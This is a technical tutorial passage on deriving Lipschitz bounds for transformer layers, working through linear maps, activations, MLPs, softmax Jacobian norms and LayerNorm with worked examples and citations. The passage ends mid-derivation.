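# Lipschitz bounds on transformer layers: deriving them from component bounds, for inputs and for weights

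## What a Lipschitz bound on a transformer layer is

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, is a chain of layers, each a function from one list of vectors to another. A bound on the whole chain limits how much a small disturbance can grow as it passes through. People want these bounds for guarantees about a model's answers and for steadier training. They derive them by bounding each part separately and combining the results with a few simple rules.

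### From one variable to many

The function $f(x)=3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3, because inputs 1 apart always give outputs 3 apart. The curve $\tanh x$ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives two examples: $e^x$, which gets steeper without limit as $x$ increases, and $\sqrt{|x|}$, which does so as $x$ approaches zero.

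The function $x^2$ is closer to what happens in a transformer, because attention also multiplies its input by itself. Here $|x^2-y^2| = |x+y|\,|x-y|$. If both inputs lie between −3 and 3, the factor $|x+y|$ is at most 6, so the output moves at most 6 times as far as the input. The ratio gets arbitrarily close to 6 for pairs of inputs near 3, so 6 is the Lipschitz constant on this interval. The number 100 is also a valid bound, but too loose to be useful. At $x=1$, the slope is only 2. On the whole line, $x^2$ has no Lipschitz bound, because its slope $2x$ grows without limit.

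For vectors the definition is the same with distances in place of absolute values. Let $f$ act on a set $D$ of inputs, its domain. Its Lipschitz constant there is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f;D)=\sup_{x\neq y\in D}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|},$$

where sup means the least upper limit over all pairs. Any number at least this large is a Lipschitz bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, keep the two words apart in the same way, and it pays to be strict about it. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for plain fully connected networks, a result of Virmaux and Scaman that Kim and colleagues cite, so nearly every figure that people publish for a large network is a bound, and may lie far above the constant.

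In many dimensions, the counterpart of the slope is the Jacobian $J_f(x)$, the matrix of all partial derivatives of $f$ at $x$. It turns a tiny step $v$ in the input into the step $J_f(x)v$ in the output. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. With Euclidean lengths on both sides, this is the spectral norm, which equals the largest singular value. The operator norm of the Jacobian at $x$ is therefore the largest rate of change of $f$ at that input. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) calls this the local Lipschitz constant.

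One theorem ties the local constants to the global one. If $f$ has a continuous derivative and $D$ is an open convex set, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, then

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f;D)=\sup_{x\in D}\|J_f(x)\|.$$

The proof is short. Pairs of points very close together reproduce the local rate, so the constant cannot be smaller than any local one. In the other direction, walk from $x$ to $y$ in a straight line and add up the changes:

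$$f(y)-f(x)=\int_0^1 J_f\big(x+t(y-x)\big)(y-x)\,dt .$$

No piece of the integral is longer than the supremum times $\|y-x\|$, so neither is the whole.

The second half needs the segment to stay inside $D$. For example, on a flat ring with inner radius 1, cut through along a thin radial slit, the polar angle changes at a rate of at most 1, but two points facing each other across the slit almost touch while their angles differ by nearly $2\pi$. Castin and colleagues state the theorem for connected sets, which is too weak a condition because the slit ring is connected. Their results still hold because the sets they work on, sequences of vectors of limited length, are convex.

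Functions with kinks need a generalized derivative. The activation ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, has slope 0 for $x<0$, slope 1 for $x>0$ and no derivative at 0. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, use Clarke's generalized gradient at such points. It contains the limits of the nearby derivatives and everything between them, which for ReLU at 0 means all slopes from 0 to 1. The largest slope is still 1, so ReLU's Lipschitz constant is 1.

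### The layer in formulas

A language model splits text into $n$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a token vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the model. We write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the token vectors and $X$ for the whole sequence. A layer maps $X$ to a new sequence of the same shape in two steps, attention and an MLP.

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work side by side, each in a smaller width $d_h$. A head computes from every token vector a query, a key and a value,

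$$q_i=W_Qx_i,\qquad k_i=W_Kx_i,\qquad v_i=W_Vx_i,$$

where the three matrices have $d_h$ rows and $d$ columns. The dot product of a query with a key gives a score, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head returns a weighted average of the values:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j p_{ij}v_j .$$

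In a model that generates text, a mask restricts both sums to positions no later than $i$. For each token, the outputs of all heads are stacked into one vector, which a final matrix $W_O$ maps back to width $d$. Many papers store token vectors as rows and write $XW$ where the formulas above have $Wx_i$. This transposes the matrices but does not change their spectral norms.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each token vector by itself. In its classic form it is $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, with an activation $\sigma$ such as GELU that acts on each number separately. Most recent models use a gated version, which *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) writes as

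$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

with $\mathrm{SiLU}(u)=u/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. The smallest model in that paper has 360 million parameters in 24 layers. Its width $d$ is 1024, split among 16 heads of width 64, the MLP widens each vector to 3072 numbers, and a sequence holds up to 4096 tokens.

Each step in the layer also adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which is called the residual addition. Normalization resets the length of each token vector. The simpler of the two common kinds is RMSNorm, $\sqrt d\,x/\|x\|$, usually followed by a learned scale $\gamma$ for each entry. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) omits the scale because the next weight matrix can absorb it. The other kind, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation,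 and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$.

Where the normalization sits varies. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recounts, the original transformer used post-norm, and some later ones use pre-norm:

| Layout | Attention step | MLP step |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $Z=X+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(X))$ | $Z+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(Z))$ |
| Post-norm | $Z=\mathrm{norm}(X+\mathrm{Attn}(X))$ | $\mathrm{norm}(Z+\mathrm{MLP}(Z))$ |

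Attention receives normalized vectors in both pre-norm and post-norm layers. In post-norm, the previous layer has normalized them, except at the first layer, whose inputs need a separate bound. We can therefore choose a number $B$ such that every token vector entering the function under study has Euclidean length at most $B$. After RMSNorm with scale 1, the length is exactly $\sqrt d$, which is 32 at width 1024. After LayerNorm with scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, we can take $B = \sqrt d\,(\max_i |\gamma_i| + \max_i |\beta_i|)$.

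The ceiling matters because dot-product attention has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs, as Kim and colleagues proved. It also depends on where the model normalizes. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a survey of technical reports on open-weight models, notes that OLMo 2 moves the normalization from the input of each step to its output. Attention then receives the running sum itself, so a derivation needs another way to find $B$, such as adding up the lengths of everything that has gone into the sum so far. OLMo 2 and Qwen3 also normalize queries and keys inside the attention head, which changes the formula for the scores. A bound derived for one architecture therefore has to be checked against these details before it is applied to another.

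Normalized vectors lie on the surface of a sphere or an ellipsoid, and this surface is not convex. One therefore usually proves the bound on the solid ball of radius $B$, which is convex and contains the surface, but the bound then also covers inputs that never occur.

### Moving the input and moving the weights

A layer's output depends on its input $X$ and on its weights, the numbers in all its matrices. An input bound limits how much the output can change when $X$ changes and the weights stay fixed. A weight bound limits how much the output can change when $X$ stays fixed and the weights change, for example through a training step or the rounding of stored numbers.

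For a single matrix, the input and weight bounds come from the same inequality. If $x$ changes by $\Delta x$, the output $Wx$ changes by $W\Delta x$, whose length is at most $\|W\|\,\|\Delta x\|$. If $W$ changes by $\Delta W$, the output changes by $\Delta W\,x$, whose length is at most $\|\Delta W\|\,\|x\|$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore $\|W\|$ for changes to the input and $\|x\|$ for changes to the weights. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu et al., 2024) reports that the second inequality is fairly tight when $\Delta W$ is a training update, because gradient updates line up with the inputs that produced them.

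In a chain, the two kinds of bound are linked. Let the whole network be $w_2w_1x$ with scalars $w_1=2$, $w_2=3$ and $x=5$, so the output is 30. The input bound is $2\cdot3=6$. Raising $w_1$ by 0.1 changes the intermediate result by 0.5, which the second factor triples to 1.5. Raising $w_2$ by 0.1 changes the output by 1. A change in an early weight passes through everything after it, so its effect is multiplied by at most the input bound of the later part. Newhouse and colleagues also stress this link. Raising both weights at once gives 32.55, a change of 2.55, while the separate effects add up to 2.5. The remaining 0.05 is the product of the two weight changes and the input, $0.1\cdot0.1\cdot5$.

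In Large and colleagues' definition, each network module has a number for its sensitivity to the input and a norm for measuring changes in its weights. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) likewise derives two separate constants for one transformer block, both of which depend on the Lipschitz constant of the softmax.

### Measuring a change in a sequence

A sequence is $n$ vectors, and there is more than one sensible way to give it a single size. The Frobenius norm takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The max-token norm looks only at the largest token vector and measures it as a root mean square (RMS) over its $d$ entries:

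$$\|X\|_F=\Big(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|X\|_{\max}=\max_i\frac{\|x_i\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

A sum of $n$ squares is at least its largest term and at most $n$ times that term. This gives the conversion that Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, uses:

$$\frac{\|X\|_F}{\sqrt{nd}}\;\le\;\|X\|_{\max}\;\le\;\frac{\|X\|_F}{\sqrt d}.$$

If the input and output have the same shape, any Lipschitz bound $K$ in one of the norms gives a bound $\sqrt n\,K$ in the other. This follows from applying the comparison between the two norms once to the output and once to the input. At 4096 tokens, the factor $\sqrt n$ is 64.

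The factor of $\sqrt n$ can occur. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the first token, so that every position receives a copy of the first value, and the values are the token vectors themselves. If the first token vector moves by a distance $\delta$ and the others stay fixed, all $n$ outputs move by $\delta$. The output as a whole then moves exactly as far as the input in the max-token norm, but $\sqrt n$ times as far in the Frobenius norm.

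A Lipschitz bound is therefore incomplete without its norm and domain. Newhouse and colleagues trained a 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound of 10 in the max-token norm. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, this converts to a bound of $10\sqrt n$ in the Frobenius norm. Papers can also define the domain differently. Emadi limits the RMS size of the token vectors, whereas $B$ is a limit on their length, so a limit of 1 in Emadi's formulas corresponds to $B=\sqrt d$.

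A matrix that maps $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers to $d_{\text{out}}$ numbers without ever increasing the RMS size of a vector can have a spectral norm as large as $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$. For the matrix that takes 1024 numbers to 3072, this is about 1.73.

### Rules for combining bounds

Suppose $f$ has Lipschitz bound $L_f$ and $g$ has $L_g$. If $g$ acts on the output of $f$, the bounds multiply:

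$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\|\le L_g\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L_gL_f\|x-y\|.$$

The line has two unstated conditions. Both functions must use the same norm at the junction, and $f$ must map its domain into the set on which $L_g$ holds. The second condition matters for attention, whose bound holds only up to length $B$.

Multiplying the constants of successive layers goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). This paper made adversarial examples widely known, which are inputs with a barely visible change that flips a network's answer. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight weight layers of the image classifier AlexNet. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, but their product is about 790,000. The paper notes that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, while a large one does not show that any exist.

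If the network adds two functions of the same input, the bounds add, by the triangle inequality:

$$\|(f+g)(x)-(f+g)(y)\|\le (L_f+L_g)\|x-y\|.$$

A residual addition $x+f(x)$ therefore has the bound $1+L_f$. For $f(x)=x$ this is exact, since the sum is $2x$. For $f(x)=-x$ the sum is always zero, but the rule still gives 2 because it uses only the sizes of the two changes, not their directions. Most of the slack in a transformer bound comes from steps like this one.

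Stacking outputs side by side, as an attention layer does with its heads, gives a smaller bound than adding them. Luo and colleagues prove that the squares of the bounds add when lengths are Euclidean, so stacking the outputs of 16 heads with bound 1 each gives a bound of $\sqrt{16}=4$, whereas adding them gives 16.

Products need more. Let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ both vary with the input. Subtract and add the mixed term $a(x)b(y)$:

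$$a(x)b(x)-a(y)b(y)=a(x)\big(b(x)-b(y)\big)+\big(a(x)-a(y)\big)b(y).$$

If the size of $a$ is at most $M_a$ and the size of $b$ is at most $M_b$, their product has the Lipschitz bound $M_aL_b+M_bL_a$. Without limits on the sizes, Lipschitz bounds on the factors do not guarantee one for the product. For example, $x^2$ is $x$ times $x$, and when $|x|\le 3$ the rule gives $3\cdot 1+3\cdot 1=6$, the same constant as before.

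Attention is a product of this kind, of softmax weights and values. The first term of the formula is the value path, in which the values change and the softmax weights stay fixed. The second is the score path, in which the softmax weights change and the values stay fixed. Emadi treats the two paths separately throughout. The softmax weights are bounded because they are positive and sum to 1, but the values can grow with the token vectors, and each score is itself a product of a query and a key. Attention therefore needs the limit $B$. The gated MLP also multiplies two functions of its input, so it needs $B$ too, unlike the classic MLP.

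These rules determine the order of the derivation. We first choose the norm and the domain, because every later number depends on them. We then bound each component over the range of inputs that can reach it, which requires tracking activation sizes as well as rates of change. Newhouse and colleagues do this in two passes, computing all the activation sizes before the Lipschitz constants. We combine the component bounds into a bound for attention, account for the residual additions to get a layer bound from the attention and MLP bounds, and multiply the layer bounds to bound the network. Weight bounds come next, since they reuse the input bounds of everything downstream. Finally, we check the bounds numerically by perturbing real inputs and real weights and measuring how far the output moves. If the ratio of output change to perturbation ever exceeds the bound by more than rounding error,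 there is a mistake in the derivation or the code.

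## Bounding the components: linear maps, activations, softmax and normalization

Most components of a layer act on one vector at a time. Weight matrices, activations and normalization act on a token vector, and softmax acts on one row of scores. If a function acts on each token separately and $L$ is a Lipschitz bound for every token, then $L$ is also a Lipschitz bound for the whole sequence, in both the Frobenius norm and the max-token norm, so we only need to bound these components on single vectors.

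### Linear maps

The linear map $f(x)=Wx+b$ has Lipschitz constant exactly $\|W\|$, with or without the bias $b$, because the bias cancels in the difference of two outputs, $f(x)-f(y)=W(x-y)$. A position vector that the model adds to each token cancels in the same way. Biases still affect the size of the output, which can reach $\|W\|\,\|x\|+\|b\|$, and some later bounds depend on sizes.

The value of $\|W\|$ depends on how we measure vectors. Take

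$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the size of a vector is its largest entry, the operator norm is the largest sum of absolute values in a row, here $4+5=9$. For Euclidean lengths it is the largest singular value, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of

$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}25&20\\20&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so the spectral norm is $\sqrt{45}\approx 6.7082$.

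For a large matrix, Kim and colleagues note that a direct computation takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, and that the usual shortcut is power iteration. Start with any vector $b$, compute the stretch $\|Wb\|/\|b\|$ as an estimate of the norm, replace $b$ by $W^\top Wb$, and repeat. In practice one also rescales $b$ to length 1 at each step, which does not change its direction. Starting from $(1,0)$, and dropping common factors, we get:

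| Step | Direction of $b$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 5 |
| 1 | (5, 4) | 6.6717 |
| 2 | (41, 40) | 6.7077 |
| Limit | (1, 1) | 6.7082 |

Each multiplication by $W^\top W$ scales the part of $b$ along $(1,1)$ by 45 and the part along $(1,-1)$ by 5, so the unwanted second part shrinks by a factor of 9 per step relative to the first. The direction of $b$ converges much more slowly when the two largest singular values are close together.

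Every estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches one vector, so it can't exceed the spectral norm. If we start from exactly $(1,-1)$, the iteration never leaves that direction and returns $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. A random start avoids this with probability 1, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which five iterations were accurate enough for fully connected and convolutional networks. Still, the estimates may be too low, so their product is not a proven upper bound. The Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$ here, is always at least as large as the spectral norm and takes one pass over the entries to compute. For a matrix with 1024 equal singular values, however, it is 32 times the spectral norm. When a finished model needs a guarantee, a full singular value decomposition is practical because each matrix needs it only once.

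When input and output have different widths, it is often more convenient to measure both by their root mean square. The operator norm then becomes

$$\|W\|_{\text{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{out}}}}\;\|W\|.$$

Newhouse and colleagues control this rescaled norm during training. In a chain of maps, the factors for the intermediate widths cancel, so an MLP that maps 1024 numbers to 3072 and back gets the same bound in both conventions, although the norm of each matrix differs between them.

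### Activations

An activation applies a one-variable function $\sigma$ to each coordinate separately, so its Jacobian at $u$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\sigma'(u_i)$. The operator norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry, so the activation's Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of $\sigma$, whatever the width.

For GELU this takes a short calculation. The function is $u\,\Phi(u)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the slope is

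$$\mathrm{GELU}'(u)=\Phi(u)+u\,\varphi(u).$$

Since $\varphi'(u)=-u\,\varphi(u)$, the derivative of the slope is $(2-u^2)\,\varphi(u)$, so the slope increases between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ and decreases outside that interval. It is $0.9214+0.2076\approx1.1289$ at $u=\sqrt2$ and about $-0.1289$ at $u=-\sqrt2$, and it approaches 1 for large positive inputs. GELU's Lipschitz constant is therefore about 1.1289, which should be rounded up to 1.129 for a strict bound.

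Published values are worth recomputing. *LAWS* (2026), a paper on caching the results of neural networks, gives GELU's maximum slope as 1.083, near $u=1.1$, but the formula above gives 1.104 at that point. The published value is about 4% below the true maximum. Across a chain of 24 MLPs, that error would make the product too small by a factor of about 2.7, so the product would no longer be a bound.

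| Activation | Steepest slope | Where |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | every $u>0$ |
| tanh | 1 | $u=0$ |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-u})$ | 1/4 | $u=0$ |
| SiLU | 1.10 | $u\approx2.40$ |
| GELU | 1.129 | $u=\sqrt2$ |
| Squared ReLU, $\max(0,u)^2$ | no limit; $2R$ if $\lvert u\rvert\le R$ | $u=R$ |

Squared ReLU has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line because its slope, like that of $x^2$, grows without bound. Newhouse and colleagues started from a baseline model that uses squared ReLU. They replaced this activation with GELU divided by 1.1289, whose steepest slope is 1.

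Bounding the size of an activation's output can require a different constant from bounding its rate of change. Since $\Phi(u)$ lies between 0 and 1, GELU never increases a number's absolute value. Newhouse and colleagues' rescaled version therefore shrinks every number by a factor of at least 1.1289, and their bound on activation sizes can use that factor. Their Lipschitz bound for the MLP also divides by 1.1289, which is a mistake because the rescaled function still has slope 1 at $\sqrt2$. The correct bound is the product of the two matrix norms, about 13% more than their formula gives.

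### The MLP

The classic MLP, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, is a chain of three maps. If $L_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the activation, the multiplication rule gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{MLP})\le\|W_2\|\;L_\sigma\;\|W_1\|.$$

*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* gives the same bound for a general activation. The bound holds for inputs of any norm if the activation has a global Lipschitz constant. Squared ReLU has none, but if the input $x$ has norm at most $B$, no entry of $W_1x$ exceeds $\|W_1\|B$. $L_\sigma$ then becomes $2\|W_1\|B$, and the bound grows with the square of $\|W_1\|$.

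A small example shows why the bound is loose. Let $W_1$ be the matrix from above, let $W_2$ be the single row $(1,-1)$, and use ReLU. The bound is $\sqrt2\cdot6.708\approx9.49$. ReLU passes a number through or sets it to zero, so the network is linear in each of a few regions. With both hidden units active, the map is $(1,-1)W_1=(-1,-5)$, with norm 5.10. With only the first active, it is $(3,0)$, with norm 3. With only the second, it is $(-4,-5)$, with norm 6.40. All these regions occur, so the exact Lipschitz constant is 6.40. The bound is about 1.5 times as large because ReLU and $W_2$ do not apply their full factor of $\sqrt2$ to the direction that $W_1$ stretches most. Two hidden units have only four on-off patterns, but a real MLP with 3072 units has up to $2^{3072}$, which is too many to list.

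The gated MLP known as SwiGLU, $W_{\text{down}}(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x)$, has no global Lipschitz constant. With one hidden unit and all weights equal to 1, it is $x\cdot\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$, which is nearly $x^2$ for large $x$, so its slope is unbounded.

On inputs of length at most $B$ we can apply the product rule. It needs a limit on the entries of each factor. An entry of $W_{\text{gate}}x$ is the dot product of $x$ with one row of the matrix, so it is at most $r_{\text{gate}}B$, where $r_{\text{gate}}$ is the length of the longest row. SiLU makes no number larger in absolute value, so the same limit holds after it. Define $r_{\text{up}}$ in the same way. With 1.1 for SiLU's steepest slope,

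$$\mathrm{Lip}\le B\,\|W_{\text{down}}\|\,\big(r_{\text{gate}}\|W_{\text{up}}\|+1.1\,r_{\text{up}}\|W_{\text{gate}}\|\big).$$

The first term covers a change in $W_{\text{up}}x$ with the gate held fixed, and the second covers a change in the gate. Since the norm of a matrix's row is at most the matrix's spectral norm, a simpler but looser bound is $2.1\,B\,\|W_{\text{down}}\|\,\|W_{\text{gate}}\|\,\|W_{\text{up}}\|$.

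Suppose the width is 1024, all three matrices have an RMS norm of 1, and the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ have length 1. With $B=32$, the gated bound is about 67, compared with 1.13 for a classic GELU MLP with the same scaling. Most of the gap arises because the token vector could point along a single row, which would make one hidden entry as large as 32. For a normalized token vector with no special relation to the row, the entry has a typical size of about 1. The bound must still cover the rare case because nothing in the architecture excludes it.

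### The softmax Jacobian

Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be one row of scores, with softmax weights $p_i=e^{u_i}/\sum_l e^{u_l}$. Raising $u_i$ increases both the numerator of $p_i$ and the common denominator, while raising another score $u_j$ increases only the denominator. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial u_i}=p_i(1-p_i),\qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial u_j}=-p_ip_j\quad(j\ne i),$$

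or, as a matrix, $J=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. If the scores change by a small vector $v$, the $i$-th weight changes by $p_i(v_i-\bar v)$, where $\bar v=\sum_jp_jv_j$ is the average change under the current weights. A weight therefore grows if its score rises by more than the average, and adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Also,

$$v^\top Jv=\sum_jp_jv_j^2-\bar v^{\,2},$$

which is the variance of the score changes under the weights $p$. With a causal mask, the same formulas apply to the visible positions only.

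How large $J$ is depends on the norms, and two recent results use different ones. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, measures scores and weights in the same $\ell_p$ norm, the $p$-th root of the sum of $p$-th powers of the absolute entries. (This exponent $p$ has nothing to do with the weights $p_i$.) The exponent 2 gives Euclidean length, 1 gives the sum of absolute values, and infinity gives the largest absolute value. The absolute entries in row $i$ of $J$ add up to

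$$p_i(1-p_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}p_ip_j=2p_i(1-p_i)\le\tfrac12 .$$

The largest row sum is the operator norm for the exponent infinity. The matrix is symmetric, so its column sums are the same, and the largest column sum is the operator norm for the exponent 1. Nair then uses an interpolation inequality, which holds for every square matrix $A$ and every exponent $p\ge1$:

$$\|A\|_p\le\|A\|_1^{1/p}\,\|A\|_\infty^{1-1/p}.$$

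With both factors on the right built from numbers no larger than 1/2, the result is at most 1/2 for every exponent.

The constant 1/2 is the smallest possible. In the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, softmax reaches the rate 1/2 whenever one weight equals 1/2, for example with scores $(\ln(n-1),0,\dots,0)$. In the $\ell_p$ norms between them, with more than two scores, the rate only approaches 1/2, as the weights approach $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,\dots,0)$. In Nair's numerical example, two scores are 0 and eight are −20, and the measured ratio is 0.49999995. Many earlier papers used the constant 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. One used 1/4, which is the largest possible entry of $J$ but too small to bound its operator norm. Yudin and colleagues had already proved the upper bound of 1/2 for the Euclidean norm.

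Nair also randomly perturbed the scores inside trained models and recorded the largest ratio over all heads, layers and tokens. The tests covered three sizes of the image model ViT, with 100 images from each of two datasets, and the language models GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, with 100 prompts from each of two datasets. No ratio exceeded 1/2. On one set of prompts, the maximum was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. Real models therefore come very close to the worst case of softmax, and no meaningfully tighter constant would hold for all their rows. However, a maximum over so many rows is little evidence about the typical row. In a causal model, the second token has only two positions to attend to, so a roughly even split there is enough to bring the ratio close to 1/2.

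Rows with many similar scores have a smaller bound. If the scores in a row differ by at most $\delta$, no weight exceeds $e^\delta/n$, and the row sum $2p_i(1-p_i)$ is at most $2e^\delta/n$. With 4096 visible tokens, this bound is below 1/2 when $\delta$ is less than about 6.9. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* bases its comparison of attention variants on this effect, but its constant, $e^\delta/n$, is too small. For example, if one of 100 equal scores rises slightly, its weight rises by 0.0099 times the change in the score and the other weights fall by the same total, so the absolute changes sum to 0.0198 times the change in the score. The published constant is only about 0.01 in this case.

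### Emadi's exact norm

In attention, the softmax weights multiply value vectors. If no value is longer than $M$, a change $\Delta p$ in the weights moves the output by at most $M\sum_j|\Delta p_j|$. So it is useful to measure the weights by the sum of their absolute changes. For the scores, the natural measure is the largest change in any one of them, because the limit $B$ on token length bounds each score separately. Emadi computes the operator norm of $J$ for this pair of norms exactly:

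$$\theta(p)=4\max_S\;p(S)\,\big(1-p(S)\big),$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the tokens and $p(S)$ is the total weight of the subset.

The derivation needs only the variance formula. Let every score change $v_j$ lie between −1 and 1. The sum of absolute changes in the weights equals $s^\top Jv$, where $s$ holds the signs of the changes. Because $J$ produces variances, which are never negative, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies:

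$$s^\top Jv\le\sqrt{s^\top Js}\;\sqrt{v^\top Jv}.$$

Variance is a convex function of the values, so it reaches its maximum over the allowed cube at a corner, where every entry is +1 or −1. Both factors are therefore largest at such vectors, and the norm is the largest variance of any such vector, attained by choosing $v=s$. If the entries are +1 on the set $S$ and −1 elsewhere, the mean is $2p(S)-1$ and the variance is $1-(2p(S)-1)^2=4p(S)(1-p(S))$.

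The norm is 1 when some group of tokens holds exactly half the weight, and smaller when no group does. In the following table, each score changes by at most one small unit. The first column gives the largest resulting change in a single weight, which is Nair's norm for the exponent infinity. The second gives the largest total change across all weights, which is Emadi's norm.

| Weights | One weight | All weights together |
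|---|---|---|
| 1000 equal weights | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 on one token | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 on one token | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| All on one token | 0 | 0 |

With 1000 equal weights, raising half the scores and lowering the other half barely changes any single weight, but it shifts weight from one half of the sequence to the other at the maximum rate. An odd number $n$ of equal weights gives $1-1/n^2$. Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so it can approach the last row but reaches it only where the mask leaves one visible token.

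Moderate concentration hardly lowers $\theta$. If we add the weights one at a time, in any order, the running total must cross 1/2 in a step no larger than the largest weight $p_{\max}$, so the total just before or just after that step is within $p_{\max}/2$ of 1/2. This gives Emadi's inequality $\theta(p)\ge1-p_{\max}^2$. For example, a row whose largest weight is 0.3 has $\theta\ge0.91$. Once a single weight exceeds 1/2, $\theta(p)$ is exactly $4p_{\max}(1-p_{\max})$.

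Emadi tracked $\theta$ in three training runs of a pre-norm model with 774 million parameters. At each checkpoint he sampled 512 rows from each of three layers, leaving out the first 16 positions. He computed a lower bound on $\theta$ for each row, because finding the best subset among hundreds of tokens is a hard problem. The median was at least 0.995 in every sampled layer at every checkpoint, while the average largest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174. These medians come from the revised version of the paper. An earlier version put $\theta$ at 1.000 at the end of training and compared layers by the 95th percentile of the sampled rows, which would be near 1 almost regardless of what the model had learned, since a few evenly split rows are enough to put it there.

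At least half of the sampled rows were therefore close to maximal sensitivity, which is a much stronger finding than one about the maximum alone. It does not extend to all rows, because in the middle layer the 5th percentile of the lower limit fell to between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the run, and the largest weights in those rows approached 0.9. The runs also covered only 2,000 updates on 131 million tokens, so they describe early training. If a bound must hold for every row, $\theta=1$ is the practical choice.

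### Normalization

The definitions of LayerNorm and RMSNorm in the previous section left out a detail that decides whether a Lipschitz bound exists. Implementations add a small positive constant $\varepsilon$ under the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. Let $c$ be the token vector minus the mean of its entries. LayerNorm is then

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{c}{\sigma(x)}+\beta,\qquad \sigma(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\|c\|^2}{d}+\varepsilon}.$$

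Without $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the effect of a small step in $x$ depends on its direction. Adding the same number to all entries changes neither $c$ nor the output. A step along $c$ that lengthens it also raises $\sigma(x)$, and the two effects nearly cancel, so the output changes at a rate of only $\varepsilon/\sigma(x)^3$. A step at right angles to both of these directions changes $c$ but not its length, so the output moves by the step divided by $\sigma(x)$. The largest of these rates is $1/\sigma(x)$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ scales this rate by at most $\max_i|\gamma_i|$, and $\beta$, like any bias, does not affect it, so the local Lipschitz constant is at most $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sigma(x)$.

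Since $\sigma(x)$ can never be smaller than $\sqrt\varepsilon$, we get a bound for all inputs, which Emadi also proves:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{LN})\le\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, this bound is about 316 for $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and 1000 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. The bound is attained when all entries of the token vector are equal, because $\sigma(x)$ is then exactly $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and LayerNorm with $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ stretches small changes by a factor of 316. A trained model may never produce such inputs, and the local constant is much smaller for token vectors with more spread. It is about 1 when the entries have a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.1 when the standard deviation is 10.

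A better bound needs a guaranteed minimum for $\sigma(x)$. If $\sigma(x)\ge s$ for every input that can occur, the bound is $\max_i|\gamma_i|/s$. The set of such inputs has a hole in the middle, so it is not convex, and the argument from the Jacobian does not apply directly. The bound still holds because a distance splits into a difference in length and a difference in direction. For vectors $a$ and $b$ of lengths $r$ and $t$,

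$$\|a-b\|^2=(r-t)^2+rt\,\Big\|\frac ar-\frac bt\Big\|^2,$$

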